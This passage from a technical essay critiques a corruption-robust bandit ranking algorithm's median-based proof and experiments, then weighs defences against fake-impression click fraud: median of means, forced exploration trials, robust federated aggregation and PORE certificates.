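In experiments the paper calls representative, M²UCB-V had 91.6% less regret than CascadeRAC and 97% to 99.6% less than the other three. M²UCB-V was best on Yelp and MovieLens at every corruption level from 5% up. On LastFM, CascadeRAC was slightly better at 20% and above. Without corruption, M²UCB-V was among the best and CascadeRAC was the worst. The researchers left out FORC because they considered it similar to CascadeRAC with a slightly weaker guarantee.

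These results don't test the theorem's algorithm at the stated corruption levels. With 500 films, a copy that assumes C = 8 needs all 40,000 visits for its opening phase. At 5% corruption, C is 2,000, so the correct opening phase would last 10 million visits. Either the good results came from copies that assumed almost no corruption, or the experiments used a shorter opening phase.

### Why the median does not remove false non-clicks

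A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a block's median is unaffected as long as fewer than half of its records are false. But if a block of nine has five clicks and four non-clicks, turning one click into a non-click changes the median from 1 to 0.

Suppose shoppers click a lamp half the time, and an attacker adds one unclicked impression for every eight genuine ones. The recorded click rate falls to 44%. If the shop randomly divides the impressions into blocks of nine, about 37% of the blocks have a majority of clicks. Calibration converts that 37% into a click rate of 44%, which the shop would also get by dividing clicks by impressions.

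The same problem arises beyond this example, because a false 0 is identical to a genuine 0 and shuffling hides when and where it came from. The estimate can then depend only on the total numbers of clicks and impressions, plus some random variation. So the proof does not establish the bound, and I see no way for this estimator to protect a product from false impressions better than an ordinary click rate does.

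The good experimental results need another explanation. M²UCB-V may do well because it divides the records afresh at every visit, which makes its estimates fluctuate. A wrongly demoted item would then sometimes get a high estimate by luck and another chance with real users. Ghaffari and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

### What happens when clicks are rare

With realistic click rates, the medians contain almost no information. At a click probability of 2%, only about 4 in 10 million blocks of nine impressions have the five or more clicks needed for a median of 1. A lamp with 10,000 impressions has about 1,100 blocks, almost certainly all with a median of 0. The same is true of a lamp with a click probability of 1%, and of either lamp after a flood.

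All these lamps get the same estimate, so the algorithm ranks them by their bonuses, which are largest for the lamps with the fewest impressions. The shop would rotate its lamps regardless of what people click. A flood of unclicked impressions couldn't reduce the target's estimate any further, but it would still reduce the target's bonus.

Calibration can't restore the lost information. The paper's error formula divides by the slope of the curve relating click probability to the chance that a block has a majority of clicks. For blocks of nine, that slope is about 1.2 at a click probability of 30% but 0.00009 at 2%. Dividing by the smaller slope multiplies any error in the average of the medians by about 11,000. The regret bound treats this factor as a constant.

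Larger blocks make the problem worse, because when the click probability is below 50%, they are less likely to have a majority of clicks. For an item with 10,000 impressions, the proof needs blocks of at least 139. With blocks that large, even if the click probability were 30%, the chance that any block had a majority of clicks would be less than one in a thousand. The pseudocode uses the proof's block-size formula to set the number of blocks instead, so its blocks keep growing as records accumulate.

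The experiments probably avoided this problem because they derived click probabilities from ratings instead of observed click rates. Ghaffari and colleagues averaged users' ratings and converted the averages into probabilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that gives values between 0 and 1, but they don't report the results. A plain sigmoid turns every positive rating into a probability above 50%, and one centred on the average rating would give a typical film 50%. If ten films each had a 50% chance of a click, 99.9% of visitors would click something, so a large percentage difference in regret could represent very few clicks.

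Other experiments also use much higher click rates than Taobao's 2.1%. The synthetic items in Xie and colleagues' main test had an average click probability of 25%. For MovieLens and Yelp, they counted any rating above 3 as a click. Their test on data from the search engine Yandex is more realistic because it estimated attractiveness from recorded clicks, but it kept only the 500 most attractive results for each query.

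A median works better if the shop first groups records that are likely to be false together. It could calculate a separate click-through rate for each day or each network and take the median of those rates, which statisticians call a median of means. In the earlier search-ad example, the one-day flood lowered the 30-day CTR from 2% to 1.41%, but it changed only one of the 30 daily rates, so their median would stay close to 2%.

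Each group must be large enough to contain several clicks. At 20 impressions a day, most days have no clicks, so the median is zero even without an attack. Weekly or monthly groups would help, but there would be fewer of them, and the median would respond more slowly to real changes. An attacker can also shift the median by spreading the flood over more than half the groups. The method works best against short bursts aimed at busy products and does little to protect a new lamp with so few impressions.

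### Forced exploration

A wrongly demoted product can recover only if genuine shoppers see it again. Forced exploration shows a product a certain number of times even when its estimated click rate doesn't justify it. UCB's bonus is meant to achieve this, but false impressions shrink it. A forced schedule should therefore not count impressions from sources the shop doesn't trust.

The opening phase of M²UCB-V is an extreme example. With 500 lamps and C = 760, it would show each lamp 7,600 times, which would take 3.8 million searches. A shop with 1,000 searches a day for desk lamps would need more than ten years to finish this phase.

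A smaller trial could still restore the ranking of one targeted lamp. Suppose the shop puts the lamp back in second place for 400 genuine shoppers. At its true CTR of 6%, it should get about 24 clicks, whereas a lamp with a true CTR of 3% would get about 12. That difference is usually enough to show that something is wrong. If the shop sets aside 5% of its 1,000 daily searches, the trial takes eight days.

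The shop has to count the trial separately, because adding its 24 clicks and 400 impressions to the flooded record of 600 clicks in 20,000 impressions would only raise the CTR from 3.00% to 3.06%. It then has to give the trial more weight than the old record, or use the trial as grounds for removing suspicious sessions.

Fake visitors could also enter the trial. If half of its 400 visitors were fake and clicked nothing, the target would get about 12 clicks and appear to deserve its low rank. Ideally, the shop would count only traffic it trusts, such as accounts with a history of paid orders. If a fifth of its shoppers qualify, the trial would take 40 days instead of eight. Regular customers may also like different lamps from first-time visitors, and an attacker can buy something cheap to make an account look trustworthy.

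Exploration also loses the shop some clicks. If the lamp that normally holds second place has a CTR of 4% and a typical demoted lamp has 1%, each trial loses about 12 clicks. That loss is small for one lamp, but testing all 500 would lose about 6,000 clicks and take 200,000 impressions. The shop would do better to test lamps whose CTR fell suddenly, especially if their impressions rose at the same time. New lamps have no earlier CTR to compare against, so they need a guaranteed minimum of trusted impressions from the start.

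### Combining updates from many devices

In federated learning to rank, a server can compare the model changes that participants' devices send before it combines them. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* tests four ways of doing this when 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of participants are malicious. Some attackers use the false clicks described earlier, while others directly alter the model changes they send.

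The four defences combine the devices' updates as follows:

- **Krum** uses the single update that is closest to its neighbours.
- **Multi-Krum** averages several such updates.
- **Trimmed mean** discards the highest and lowest values for each model weight and averages the rest.
- **Median** takes the middle value for each weight.

These rules can reject an attacker who proposes an extreme change. Suppose seven devices propose raising a weight by 1 and three propose lowering it by 10. Taking the average would lower the weight by 2.3, while taking the median would raise it by 1. Attackers who resemble ordinary users, or who make up most of the participants, are much harder to exclude this way.

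Rare clicks also bias the median and the trimmed mean. Suppose 100 honest phones each show the target lamp once, and six owners click it. If the model predicts clicks and already estimates 6%, each click produces an update of +0.94 to the lamp's score and each non-click an update of −0.06, before the step size is applied. The average update is zero, as it should be. The median is −0.06, so using it lowers the lamp's score even without an attacker. A trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 10% also gives −0.06, because it removes all six clicks.

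This example exaggerates the problem for real federated systems, where a device usually combines several searches and many products share the same weights. It still shows why a shop should test a defence on honest data first, and the thesis includes such a test.

The thesis also treats differences between honest users as a separate problem. Krum could mistake a small group with unusual tastes for attackers, which would hurt niche products most. The thesis proposes using stored past updates to remove the influence of any participant the server identifies as malicious. It tests this by having the departing participant poison the model before the removal.

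### What a certificate for ratings covers

PORE, a defence for recommenders, provides a certificate, which is a proof that an attack of a given size can't change the output by more than a stated amount. It trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and combines their votes on what to recommend. If ten of 100,000 users are fake and each sample contains 1,000 users, about 90% of the samples contain no fake users. PORE can therefore guarantee that at least a certain number of the items recommended to a user come from a chosen set, such as the items she would have seen without the attack.

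The certificate covers ratings added by up to a stated number of fake users. It doesn't cover unclicked impressions in a separate click log, or a ranking model that learns from that log. Even if the certificate guarantees that four of ten recommendations will remain, the target may be one of the other six.

A shop could apply the same sampling to impressions by treating each visitor as one user. But a rating attack may need only a few accounts, while the attack in the desk-lamp example added 10,000 fake sessions to 10,000 genuine ones. If each session came from a different visitor, about half of every sample would be fake, and the vote would offer no protection.
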